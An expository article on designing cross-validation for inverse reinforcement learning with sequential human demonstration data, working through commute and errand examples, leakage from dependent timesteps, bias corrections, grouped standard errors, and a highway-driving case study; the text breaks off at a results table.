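# Cross-validation designs for sequential human demonstration data

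## Demonstration data and held-out likelihood

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person acting wants more. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. The recordings, called demonstrations, are sequences of states, such as positions on a map, with the action the person took in each. IRL suits tasks like walking and driving, which people do easily but would struggle to write down as a reward (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

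Researchers usually check an inferred reward by holding out part of the recordings, fitting the reward to the rest, and measuring how probable the fitted model makes the held-out actions. Cross-validation repeats this several times, holding out a different part each time. With human demonstrations, researchers must first choose what unit to hold out. It could be a few seconds of a drive, a whole trip, a day, a person or a city, and the same method can score quite differently on each.

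### A reward for a short commute

A driver is going from home to work. A back road leads from home to work in 9 minutes, and a main road leads from home to a river junction in 4. From the junction, the driver can reach work by a toll bridge in 2 more minutes, an old bridge in 6 or a ring road in 8. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action, which in this example is the map.

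A linear reward is a weighted sum of an action's features: $r(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a)$. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) uses rewards of this form. Suppose the features are minutes and tolls, with weights of −0.5 per minute and −1 per toll. The toll bridge then has a reward of −2, the old bridge −3 and the ring road −4. The main road has a reward of −2 and the back road −4.5.

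A driver who always maximised reward would cross the toll bridge every day, for a total of −4. Real drivers vary, so most IRL models assume a *soft-optimal* or Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are more probable and no permitted action has probability zero. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.) For a trip with a definite end and no chance in the dynamics, the policy comes from three equations:

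$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\{Q(s,a) - V(s)\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the action leads to, so $Q$ is the reward of an action plus the value of what comes after it. $V$ is a softened maximum of $Q$ over the available actions. Where the dynamics involve chance, the first equation uses the average of $V$ over the possible next states. Taking logarithms of the last line gives the identity behind every likelihood score in this subject:

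$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The calculation runs backwards from work, whose value is 0. At the river, $V = \log(e^{-2} + e^{-3} + e^{-4}) = -1.592$, which gives the toll bridge a probability of 0.665, the old bridge 0.245 and the ring road 0.090. At home, the main road has $Q = -2 - 1.592 = -3.592$ and the back road has $Q = -4.5$. So $V = -3.253$, which gives the main road a probability of 0.713 and the back road 0.287.

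More general versions divide $Q$ by a temperature, which is 1 in the commute example. As the temperature falls to zero, the driver always picks the best action. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) notes that choices become uniformly random as it rises, although the values in that paper assume optimal later choices, while the equations above assume soft ones. Doubling the temperature and all the weights together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so analysts normally fix one of them. Economists derive the same policy from logit models of dynamic choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the randomness in these models represents influences on the driver that the analyst cannot see.

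So far the weights were given, but IRL has to find them, commonly by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a linear reward, the likelihood improves when the weights move in the direction of the difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and those the current policy would produce. Under the weights above, the probability of paying the toll on a trip is 0.713 × 0.665, or about 0.47. If 60 of 100 recorded trips included the toll, its weight should move up from −1 towards zero. The algorithm adjusts every weight slightly, recomputes the policy and repeats until the totals agree.

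The reward weights can still apply when the road network changes. If the old bridge closes, solving the same equations without it lowers the probability of the main road from 0.713 to 0.652, though the driver's dislike of travel time and tolls has not changed. Computing a new policy from a fixed reward in this way is called *re-planning*, and the hope of doing it is a major reason to infer a reward instead of copying the driver's habits.

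### Scoring three choices

Now suppose the analyst held out two trips, which contain three actions in total. On the first trip, the driver took the main road and then the toll bridge. On the second, the driver took the back road.

| Held-out action | Options | Model: Q − V | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2 | −3.592 + 3.253 = −0.339 | −0.693 |
| Toll bridge | 3 | −2 + 1.592 = −0.408 | −1.099 |
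| Back road | 2 | −4.5 + 3.253 = −1.247 | −0.693 |
| Average per decision | | **−0.664** | **−0.828** |

The average in the third column is the *held-out log-likelihood* per decision. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and higher is better. Its exponential, 0.515, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the three actions. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) derives this interpretation for a model of human choices in psychological tasks. The last column shows the score for chance, which gives every permitted action the same probability. The fitted reward scores 0.164 nats per decision higher than chance on average, although it scores lower than chance on the back road.

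A log-likelihood means little without the uniform-choice baseline, which depends on how many actions are open at each step. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of ships in the Arctic, uniform choice among the permitted actions scores −1.90 on the test data, equivalent to between six and seven options per decision. A score of −1.5 would be better than chance there but very bad on the commute. Scores can also fall far below the baseline. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one comparison method started at a mean of about −10 when given few demonstrations of a simulated lunar landing, while uniform choice among the four possible actions would have scored −1.39.

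The result also depends on how decisions are weighted. The Arctic study reports two averages, one of which gives every decision equal weight. With that weighting, the model scores higher than uniform choice on the commute, as in the table. If the scores are averaged within each trip first, so that both trips count equally, the model scores lower, at −0.810 against −0.795. Three actions are far too few to support a conclusion, but real datasets also mix long and short trips, and Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Model validation in machine learning* that pooling records favours the groups that contribute the most.

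The full probability of a trip also includes the probability of each next state under the dynamics. Those terms do not depend on the reward, so they drop out of the fit, and the per-decision score omits them too. When the dynamics are deterministic, the values at intermediate junctions cancel, and the log probability of a whole trip is its total reward minus the value at the start. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) gives this result in its review of route-choice models. For the first held-out trip, the log probability is −4 + 3.253 = −0.747, the sum of the first two rows.

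When the true reward is unknown, as it is for a commuter, a learned reward can still be evaluated by likelihood, which needs only the recorded actions. In a simulation, the researcher wrote the true reward and can compare the inferred reward with it, or measure how much true reward the inferred policy loses. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes both measures and notes that the second requires the true reward, which limits its use.

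Held-out likelihood tests a reward only through the behaviour it predicts, and many rewards predict the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer call the problem underconstrained for this reason. In the commute example, subtracting 1 from the reward for the main road and adding 1 to the reward for every road out of the river junction leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no held-out trip on this map could distinguish the two rewards. They add that other differences between rewards do change behaviour, but may do so only in states that the demonstrations never reach. For example, if no recorded driver ever had the option of a ferry, the data can't show how drivers value ferries.

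### K-fold cross-validation

Keeping back a single block of data makes the score hostage to which block it was. *K-fold cross-validation* spreads the risk. The analyst divides the data into K parts, called folds, and fits the model K times, each time without one fold, scoring that fold with the model that never used it. For N decisions in all, the result is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in \text{fold } k} \log \pi_{\hat\theta_{-k}}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

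where $\hat\theta_{-k}$ are the weights fitted without fold k. With five folds, each fit uses about four fifths of the data and every decision gets one held-out score.

That formula uses K different sets of weights, and none of them is the set the analyst will publish, which normally comes from a fit to all the data. It is therefore unclear which model's performance the score measures. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression on independent data, the score estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the one fitted model. Their proof does not cover IRL, but it is probably safer to read a cross-validated reward's score in a similar way, as a measure of a method for fitting rewards to data of this kind. They also found the usual error bars too narrow, since the folds share most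 of their training data. In one simulation, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

Textbook accounts of K-fold assume independent observations, and timesteps of a drive are plainly not independent. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, show that independence is more than the method needs. Their condition is that each held-out fold relates to the fitted data as future data will relate to the data used for training. Formally, the pair (fold, remaining data) must have the same joint distribution as the pair (future data, training data). The argument is short: if two pairs have the same distribution, any quantity computed from them has the same expected value, and prediction error is such a quantity. The paper works with squared error, but this step holds equally for a log-likelihood. (It sets aside the small loss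 from training on fewer data than the final fit will use.)

In their running example, observations fall into clusters, and all members of a cluster share a hidden offset. Randomly shuffled folds give an unbiased estimate despite this correlation if the model will later predict new observations from the same clusters, but not if it will predict observations from new clusters. In driving data, the clusters could be drivers and the offset a strong dislike of tolls. Shuffled trips are then a fair test for a navigation app that predicts what its existing users will do next, but they overstate its accuracy for a new customer because of *leakage*. Leakage is information about the held-out actions that reaches the model through the fitted data and would be absent in the intended use.

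### What an analyst can hold out

Demonstration data has four nested levels. A *timestep* is one state and the action taken in it. A *trajectory* is a continuous sequence of timesteps, such as a trip. A *session* is one sitting, day or recording, and can contain several trajectories. A *demonstrator* is the person, or the crew acting as one, whose behaviour is recorded across sessions. If 40 commuters each record two trips a day for ten days, the dataset has 800 trajectories and 400 sessions but only 40 demonstrators. Baygin and colleagues count brain recordings the same way, treating 600 segments from 30 subjects as 30 independent units for any claim about new subjects. Real datasets often lack a level or the labels for it. A file of trips without driver identifiers may contain many trips by one person, and nobody can then keep that person's trips together.

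*Environments*, the maps, roads or tasks in which people act, do not fit into this order, because many people may drive on one map and one person may drive on several. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, fitted part of a model to the training episodes of each of 52 participants in a highway task and scored it on four held-out scenarios. This split keeps every participant in the fitted data but changes the scenarios, whereas holding out a participant would leave the scenarios the same. A *crossed split* holds out people and environments together, so that both are new when the model is scored.

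For the commuters, there are five questions an analyst could put to the same inferred reward.

| Question: how well does the reward predict… | Held out | What the fitted data may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| the rest of this trajectory? | Timesteps | Other moments of the same trip |
| another trajectory? | Whole trips | The same driver's other trips, even that day's |
| another day? | Sessions | The same driver on other days |
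| another person? | Demonstrators | Other drivers on the same roads |
| another environment? | Maps, roads or tasks | The same drivers elsewhere |

Baygin and colleagues advise identifying what will be new to the model when it is used before choosing how to split the data. In practice, people often choose a split for convenience, which for travel data means randomly assigning trips to the training and test sets. Tran and colleagues consider this often inadequate because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both sets.

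### Choosing a model and reporting its score

Analysts use held-out data both to select a model and to test it, but the same data cannot safely serve both purposes. Selection includes choosing which features to include, how strongly to penalise large weights, and when to stop training. The final test measures how well the chosen model predicts.

Using the same cross-validation scores to choose a setting and to report its performance tends to overstate that performance, because the best score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose ten candidate settings all have a true score of −0.70, and cross-validation measures each with an independent, roughly normal error of about 0.02. The best of the ten measured scores will on average be about −0.67, and the apparent improvement is entirely noise. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) study this effect in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in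 cross-validation* and propose a way to estimate it from the folds.

In the highway study, loss on the four held-out scenarios was lowest at 400 to 600 gradient steps, and the reported fit used 600. If the number of steps were chosen from that curve, the four scenarios would become selection data, and the final score would have to come from new scenarios.

The simplest remedy is to split the data three ways, with training data for fitting the weights, validation data for choosing the settings and test data for one final score. Where data are scarce, *nested* cross-validation can be used instead. It chooses the settings by cross-validating within the outer training data, then scores the result on the held-out outer fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and ten candidate settings, this takes 255 fits, and each IRL fit has to solve for a new policy every time the weights change.

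Nested cross-validation also requires choosing the unit of the inner split. If the outer folds hold out drivers but the inner folds split trips at random, the final score is still a fair estimate of performance on new drivers. But the settings are chosen for how well they predict drivers already in the training data, and they may work poorly for new ones.

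## Why dependent data raise held-out likelihood

Suppose a driver crosses a city grid, turning left or right at every junction, with an unrecorded errand on each trip. Half of the errands raise the log-odds of a left turn by 2, and half lower them by 2. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of turning left to that of turning right. In a soft-optimal model they equal $Q(s,\text{left}) - Q(s,\text{right})$, so an errand works like 2 extra units of reward in one direction. If nothing else favours either direction, the driver turns left with probability 0.881 on a trip with a leftward errand and 0.119 on a trip with a rightward one.

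If each trip has 100 turns and an analyst randomly assigns the turns to five folds, about 80 other turns from the same trip are in the training data for each held-out turn. Those 80 turns are enough to identify which direction the errand favored. A model can use them if its features distinguish trips, as an exact departure time would, and it will then assign the more likely turn its true probability of 0.881. Its expected held-out log-likelihood is 0.881 log 0.881 + 0.119 log 0.119, or −0.37 nats per decision.

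A new trip has no turns in the fitted data. Suppose the model assigns it the errand from the old trip with the closest departure time, which amounts to picking an errand at random. Half the time the errand is right and the score is again −0.37. Otherwise the model gives a probability of 0.881 to the less likely turn and scores 0.881 log 0.119 + 0.119 log 0.881, or −1.89. The average is −1.13. A model that does not use errands gives both turns a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69 on any trip.

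| Model | Random timesteps | New trips |
|---|---|---|
| Learns each trip's errand | −0.37 | −1.13 |
| Ignores errands | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The errand-learning model leads by 0.33 nats per decision when tested on randomly held-out timesteps, but trails by 0.43 when tested on new trips. An analyst who relied on the random-timestep score would therefore choose a model that predicts new trips worse than a coin toss.

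The −0.37 would be the right score for filling gaps in a GPS record, where the turns before and after each gap are known. A navigation app that follows a new trip as it happens is an intermediate case. After one turn, the app could calculate a probability of 0.881² + 0.119² = 0.79 that the next turn will go the same way, for an expected score of −0.51 on that second turn. So the errand is also useful on a new trip, provided the model doesn't assume an errand at the start and infers it from that trip's turns.

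### The condition and the size of the bias

When the held-out and future states come from the same distribution, Rabinowicz and Rosset reduce their condition for unbiased cross-validation to one on a single outcome:

$$P(y_k \mid x_k, T_{-k}) = P(y_{te} \mid x_{te}, T_{-k})$$

Here $y_k$ is a held-out outcome (1 for left, 0 for right), $x_k$ holds the features of its state, and $T_{-k}$ is the fitted data, which excludes that outcome's fold. $y_{te}$ and $x_{te}$ are the outcome and features of a real prediction target. The condition requires the fitted data to be exactly as informative about the held-out turn as about the turns the model will predict in use. In the errand example, the probability of left is close to 0.881 or 0.119 on the left-hand side of the equation, because the fitted data reveal the errand, but it is 0.5 on the right-hand side, which is for a new trip.

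To find the size of the resulting bias, we start with squared error, which for a prediction $\hat y$ expands as $(y-\hat y)^2 = y^2 - 2y\hat y + \hat y^2$. The averages of $y^2$ and $\hat y^2$ are the same for held-out points and real targets, because each point, taken alone, has the same distribution. Only the average of $y\hat y$ can differ. If predictions covary more with held-out outcomes than with real targets, the cross-validated error is too low by twice the difference in covariance.

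For models whose predictions are weighted sums of the fitted outcomes, such as least squares, Rabinowicz and Rosset write the correction as

$$w_{cv} = \frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr}\{H_{cv}\operatorname{Cov}(y,y)\} - n\,h_{te}\operatorname{Cov}(y_{tr},y_{te})\right]$$

The vector $y$ lists the outcomes of all $n$ observations, and $\operatorname{Cov}(y,y)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between them. Row $k$ of $H_{cv}$ contains the weights that predict observation $k$ from the other folds, with zeros for its own fold. The trace $\operatorname{tr}$ sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The row $h_{te}$ contains the weights that predict the real target $y_{te}$ from the training outcomes $y_{tr}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the features. Adding $w_{cv}$ to the cross-validated error gives an unbiased estimate of the error in use.

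Suppose speed readings on the same trip share an offset with a variance of 9, and a model predicts each held-out reading from the average of the others on its trip. The covariance between prediction and outcome is then 9. If the model will later predict readings on a new trip from an old trip's average, that covariance drops to zero, so the correction is 2 × 9 = 18.

Rabinowicz and Rosset tested the correction on simulated clustered data with 400 observations in total. The corrected estimates had a mean within 0.2 of the true error of 60.00 and a standard deviation of 12 to 13. The correction removes bias, but the estimate from any one dataset can still be far from the true error.

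They also show that a model can gain from this dependence without representing the clusters. Generalised least squares estimates only the average effect of each feature, yet its cross-validated error is still a biased estimate of its error on new clusters, because its coefficients partly fit chance patterns in the sampled clusters. The same applies to a linear reward with no trip identifier. If 14 of 20 recorded trips happened to be for errands that lay to the left, the weight on left turns would rise, which would help predict held-out turns from the same 20 trips.

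### The correction for log-likelihood

The loss behind a likelihood score is cross-entropy, which is minus the log probability of what happened. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, prove that the same condition is sufficient for any loss. They then derive the bias for every loss of the form

$$L(y,\hat y) = L_1(\hat y) - L_2(\hat y)\,y + L_3(y)$$

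where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ can be any functions. Squared error fits this form with $L_2 = 2\hat y$. For a choice between two actions, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of left, the cross-entropy is $-y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$, and collecting the terms that contain $y$ gives

$$L_2(\hat y) = \log\frac{\hat y}{1-\hat y}$$

which is the predicted log-odds of left. As before, the terms that involve only the prediction or only the outcome cancel, leaving

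$$w_{cv} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\{L_2(\hat y_i^{cv}),y_i\} - \operatorname{Cov}\{L_2(\hat y_{te}),y_{te}\}$$

where $\hat y_i^{cv}$ is the prediction for observation $i$ from the fit that left out its fold, and $\hat y_{te}$ is the prediction for a real target. Since $w_{cv}$ is an addition to the loss, the analyst subtracts it from the held-out log-likelihood.

In the errand example, the errand-learning model predicts log-odds of +2 or −2. On random held-out timesteps, the covariance between these log-odds and the outcome is ½ × 2 × 0.881 − ½ × 2 × 0.119 = 0.76. On new trips, the errand the model learned is unrelated to the real one, so the covariance is zero. The corrected score is −0.37 − 0.76 = −1.13, which matches the direct calculation. The model that ignores errands always predicts log-odds of 0, so its covariance with the outcome is zero and its score needs no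 correction.

The ranking reverses because the bias depends on the model. Yuval and Rosset found the same reversal in a simulation with 110 yes-or-no outcomes from ten people on five days. Each person and each day had a hidden effect on the outcomes. They compared models with two, seven and ten features over 2,000 simulated datasets. For predictions about new people on new days, ordinary cross-validation ranked the three models in the reverse of their true order, while the corrected scores ranked them correctly.

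With more than two actions, the same argument gives a sum over actions, in which each term is the covariance between the log probability of an action and an indicator for whether the driver took it. To estimate such covariances, Yuval and Rosset fit a model of the hidden effects, draw new effects and outcomes from it, refit the predictor to the simulated data and measure the covariance there. They warn that the repeated fits can require too much computation to be practical, as they often would in IRL, and propose shortcuts for some kinds of model. Both papers also assume that the features of different observations are independent draws, whereas in a demonstration each turn determines the next junction.

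A *grouped split*, which keeps all data from one trip or person on the same side of the split, is usually the more practical remedy. It changes the held-out data to match the intended use, so the analyst doesn't have to model the errands. Rabinowicz and Rosset object that leaving out one cluster at a time forces the number of folds to equal the number of clusters, and can give a biased estimate when clusters differ greatly in size. Putting several groups in each fold removes the constraint on the number of folds, but the bias is still a concern when trips have very different lengths.

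### Errands, repeated contexts and personal traits

An errand that the model doesn't include can affect a driver's behaviour for many timesteps. Heavy rain, a slow lorry ahead or a passenger in a hurry would do the same over shorter stretches. Such causes produce *autocorrelation*, meaning that timesteps close together in a trajectory resemble each other.

Autocorrelation can make a model appear to predict random noise. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) generated 3,000 random numbers and had a model predict, at each point, the sum of the next 20. Past numbers could not predict these sums, but neighbouring sums share 19 of their 20 terms. The model found the point in the training data with the most similar recent history, measured by four moving averages, and copied the sum that followed it. Because moving averages change slowly, similar points tended to be close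 in time. With five shuffled folds, the predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the true sums. With five contiguous blocks, which used the same share of the data for training, the correlation was 0.004.

Li then removed the training points around each test point. The correlation was 0.34 when only the test point was removed, 0.13 without the two nearest points on each side, 0.02 without the nearest eight, and about zero without the nearest 14. Li also proves that the bias from training on later data is at most $2M\beta(\delta)$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the distance from the test point to the nearest later training point, and $\beta(\delta)$ measures how strongly the past depends on a future that begins $\delta$ steps later. The bound depends on how close the later data are, not on how much there is. It applies to a log-likelihood only if the model's probabilities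 stay above some minimum, since a log probability has no lower limit.

Dependence distorts model selection as well as the reported score. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024) notes that positive autocorrelation makes the error of overfitted models look too small, so analysts tend to select models that are too complex. It proposes leaving each test point's neighbours out of the training data along with the point itself. If dependence fades with distance but never reaches zero, no gap removes it entirely, and the analyst has to decide how much to accept.

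Leaving a time gap between training and test data does not remove shared contexts. Someone who drives from home to the same gym every Tuesday passes the same junctions each week, and a flexible model can predict each turn from the one taken there last month. Suppose that at each junction some fixed feature missing from the model, such as a smoother road, shifts the log-odds by +2 or −2. As in the errands example, a model that memorises junctions would have an average log-likelihood of −0.37 per choice at familiar junctions, and −1.13 at new ones if it guessed there from an unrelated junction. Travel diaries that record repeated journeys make it possible to measure this effect through the performance gap between flexible and linear models.

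This kind of leakage can occur even if the driver has no hidden errands or moods. The random split puts more familiar junctions in the held-out data than there will be in the intended use, so the states violate the full condition. The corrections above would miss this leakage because they assume that held-out and future states are equally similar to the fitted ones.

Personal traits last even longer. A driver's lasting preference for left turns or dislike of tolls helps a model predict that driver's new trips, but not a new driver's. Yuval and Rosset consider the equivalent case of a known person on a new day. In that case, the person's effect counts as legitimate information, and the bias comes only from covariance that remains after fixing the personal effects, such as covariance between observations from the same day.

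In shopping data from a Black Friday sale, Rabinowicz and Rosset fitted models to all the purchases of 100 customers and used them to predict what 900 other customers would spend per purchase. Over 50 repetitions, the best model for new customers used only the product category. Ordinary cross-validation selected a model with more features, while the corrected version selected the category-only model. The extra features included age, gender, marital status and, in the largest model, occupation and city type. Among only 100 customers, a combination of these nearly identifies a person, which probably explains why they seemed to help.

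Yuval and Rosset found a similar bias when cross-validating a neural network that judged whether celebrities were smiling in photographs. They trained it on about 2,000 images of 100 people and tested it on 900 others. Ordinary tenfold cross-validation gave a biased estimate of its performance on the new faces, and their correction removed most of the bias.

### When random timesteps are harmless

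Shuffling timesteps does little harm if the state already contains everything that links one action to another. In the errand example, recording the errand and adding it to the state would be enough. The model could then use the errand on new trips as well, and −0.37 would be the right score for both splits.

Most IRL models assume that action probabilities depend only on the current state, as they do under a soft-optimal policy. If this assumption held and new trips resembled the old ones, holding out random timesteps would give nearly the same score as holding out whole trips. A large difference therefore suggests that the state omits something that affects actions, or that randomly held-out timesteps repeat contexts from the training data that new trips do not.

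The best-known defence of ordinary K-fold for time series rests on a similar idea. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that K-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value of a series from its own recent values, if the model's errors are uncorrelated. Those recent values correspond to the state. In the paper's experiments, K-fold compared favourably with testing only on the end of the series and with methods that drop nearby data.

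The theorem applies only to purely autoregressive models. A model that predicts turns only from the last few turns has no input that identifies the trip. The errand-learning model also receives the departure time, which does identify the trip, so the theorem does not cover it. Most models of driving also use outside information such as road type, destination and time of day.

The condition on errors also needs checking. In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman document software that tests the errors for serial correlation, and they warn against using the cross-validated scores if the test finds any. But a model can pass this test and still have an inflated score. In the errand example, the model that ignores errands would fail, since its errors on any two turns of the same trip have a correlation of 0.58. The errand-learning model would pass, because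 its errors are independent once it has learned the errand. The test detects dependence that a model has failed to capture, and the errand-learning model has captured all of it, but in a way that will not work on new trips.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that some bias remains even where the theorem applies. Suppose each value in a series is a fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. If Wednesday's value is held out, it is no longer an outcome in the fit, but it is still the input for predicting Thursday. The shock in the held-out value therefore influences the fitted coefficient. Lusompa proves that the resulting covariance is not zero in general, even if the shocks cannot be predicted from the past. It disappears as the series grows longer, but in a short series it can differ between models and so change which one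 is selected. Lusompa does not give a typical size for it.

Demonstrations have the same structure, since each action helps determine the next state. If an analyst holds out a left turn but fits the timestep after it, the fitted data include the street the turn led to. The effect is probably tiny with thousands of timesteps and a few reward weights. Holding out whole trajectories avoids it, because the later states are held out along with the action.

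Conditions can also change between the recordings and the intended use, and Li points out that no gap between training and test data corrects for this. Training data from both before and after a test period already reflect the conditions of that period, whereas a deployed model is trained only on data from before its use.

### False precision

Even a fair split can make an analyst too confident. Suppose the held-out data contain 20 trajectories of 100 timesteps and the model was fitted to other trajectories entirely, so that its average score is unbiased. There are 2,000 scored decisions, but those from one trajectory tend to be high or low together. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in per-decision scores that comes from differences between trajectories. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, there for test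 questions written from shared templates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions, $m$ is the average number per group, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative. With $\rho = 0.2$, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the 2,000 decisions carry the information of about 96.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, treating all 2,000 as independent gives a standard error of 0.011 instead of the correct 0.051. An improvement of 0.05 nats over a known baseline would then appear to be more than four standard errors when it is actually about one.

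Recording longer trajectories barely helps. With 200 timesteps in each of the 20 trajectories, the effective sample size rises only from 96 to 98, and it can never exceed 20/0.2 = 100. Recording 40 trajectories of the original length would double it to 192. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for a single group of correlated judgments. But adjusting for repeated prompts made almost no difference in the paper's data on people's choices between chatbot answers, because few prompts appeared more than once. The size of the adjustment therefore has to be estimated from the dataset being analyzed.

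Analysts can skip the estimate of $\rho$ and compute the standard error directly over groups. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) starts from the usual standard error and adds the products of deviations within each group. Apart from a negligible adjustment, that comes to

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\right)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of decision $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average. Deviations within a group are summed before squaring, so they cancel if they are unrelated and accumulate if they share a sign. When all trajectories have the same length, this is nearly the same as averaging the scores within each trajectory, taking the standard deviation of the 20 averages and dividing it by √20. To compare two rewards, the analyst should apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each decision, since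 some trips are hard for both.

Grouped standard errors do not correct for leakage. In the errand example with 20 trips of 100 turns, the errand-learning model scores about equally well on every trip under the random split, so the scores have no intraclass correlation. The model would score −0.37 with a standard error of 0.014, grouped or not, although its true score on new trips is more than 50 standard errors lower. On new trips, the model scores about −0.37 on some whole trips and −1.89 on others, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.58. The average of −1.13 is unbiased, but its standard error is 0.17, while a calculation without grouping would give 0.02.

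For a claim about new drivers, the groups in the formula must be drivers, not trajectories. If only four drivers recorded the 20 trajectories, there are four groups, too few for the formula to work well. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), a study of experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, explains that ignoring groups makes nominal 95% intervals contain the truth far less than 95% of the time. Grouping the errors fixes this as the number of groups grows, but the paper checks small samples by simulation. With only a handful of drivers, reporting each driver's score separately is more informative than relying on any single error bar.

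## Splitting by timestep: five-second windows from one highway drive

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) inferred a separate reward for each of 100 highway drivers and tested it on other moments of the same drive. The data come from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a public dataset that includes the tracks of nearly 3,000 vehicles on the US-101 highway, with positions recorded ten times a second. A vehicle crosses the recorded stretch in 50 to 70 seconds, so the study has about a minute of data on each driver.

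### Choosing among five-second plans

Huang and colleagues treat five seconds of driving as a single choice. They assume that a driver imagines several plans for the next five seconds, predicts how each would turn out and picks one, favouring those with more reward. A plan's reward is a weighted sum of eight features, added up over its timesteps. One feature is speed, and three describe comfort: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Two measure the risk from the vehicles in front and behind, and this risk shrinks as the time gap to them grows. The last two are collisions and the speed that other vehicles lose by making way.

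Nobody can observe the plans a driver rejected, so a sampler generates about 30 candidate plans for each five-second window. Each starts from the driver's actual position and speed and follows a smooth curve to some final speed, in the same lane or a neighbouring one. A simulator then plays out each candidate in the recorded traffic. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, but if the candidate leaves one of them too little room, a standard car-following model takes over that vehicle and slows it down.

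The probability of the recorded plan $\zeta$ is then

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp(\theta^\top f_i)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ holds the plan's feature totals and $f_i$ those of candidate $i$ out of $M$. This is the soft-optimal policy of the commute example with a single decision and no value after it. The fit also works as it did there, apart from a small penalty on large weights.

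Choosing uniformly among 30 candidates would give a log-likelihood of −log 30, or −3.40 nats per window. On the training windows, the personal rewards average −2.06 and a single general reward for all drivers averages −2.41. Huang and colleagues report no log-likelihood for the test windows. Their test measure, human likeness, is the distance in metres between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest endpoint among the three most probable candidates, so lower is better. It is more lenient than a likelihood because a reward that ranks the closest candidate third scores the same as one that ranks it first.

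### Fifty windows from one minute

Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's pass evenly into 50 five-second windows, then randomly chose 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. This splits the timesteps of one continuous trajectory, the whole pass, although they call each window a trajectory.

Fifty five-second windows total 250 seconds, so each moment of a 60-second pass falls in about four windows on average. The paper does not give the spacing, so the following figures are calculated from its description. If the windows are evenly spaced, with the first starting at 0 seconds and the last at 55, they start 55/49, or about 1.1, seconds apart. An interior window then overlaps the four windows before it and the four after it, and shares about 3.9 of its five seconds with each immediate neighbour.

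Suppose such a window is in the test set. The other 49 windows consist of 14 test windows and 35 fitted ones, so the chance that none of its eight neighbours was fitted is

$$\binom{14}{8}\bigg/\binom{49}{8} = \frac{3{,}003}{450{,}978{,}066} \approx 0.000007$$

or about 7 in a million. On a 70-second pass an interior window overlaps only six others, and the chance is still only about 2 in 10,000. Complete coverage is also the usual case. On the 60-second pass, the chance that the fitted windows between them contain every moment of an interior test window is about 94%.

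Recorded driving is jerkier than the sampled curves, so Huang and colleagues replace each recorded window with a smooth curve from its starting state to its end state before fitting. Overlapping windows therefore don't contribute exact copies of the seconds they share. But two windows that start 1.1 seconds apart in the same lane change still have similar starting and end states, and nearly the same vehicles around them.

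### What "robust" can mean here

For the general reward, the study used 150 windows from 20 vehicles and scored the result on the same test windows as the personal rewards. It also tested two simpler models, one that combines standard rules for car-following and lane changes, and one that keeps the vehicle's velocity constant.

| Model | Training error (m) | Test error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rewards | 1.572 | 2.066 |
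| General reward | 2.231 | 2.681 |
| Car-following and lane-change rules | – | 4.504 |
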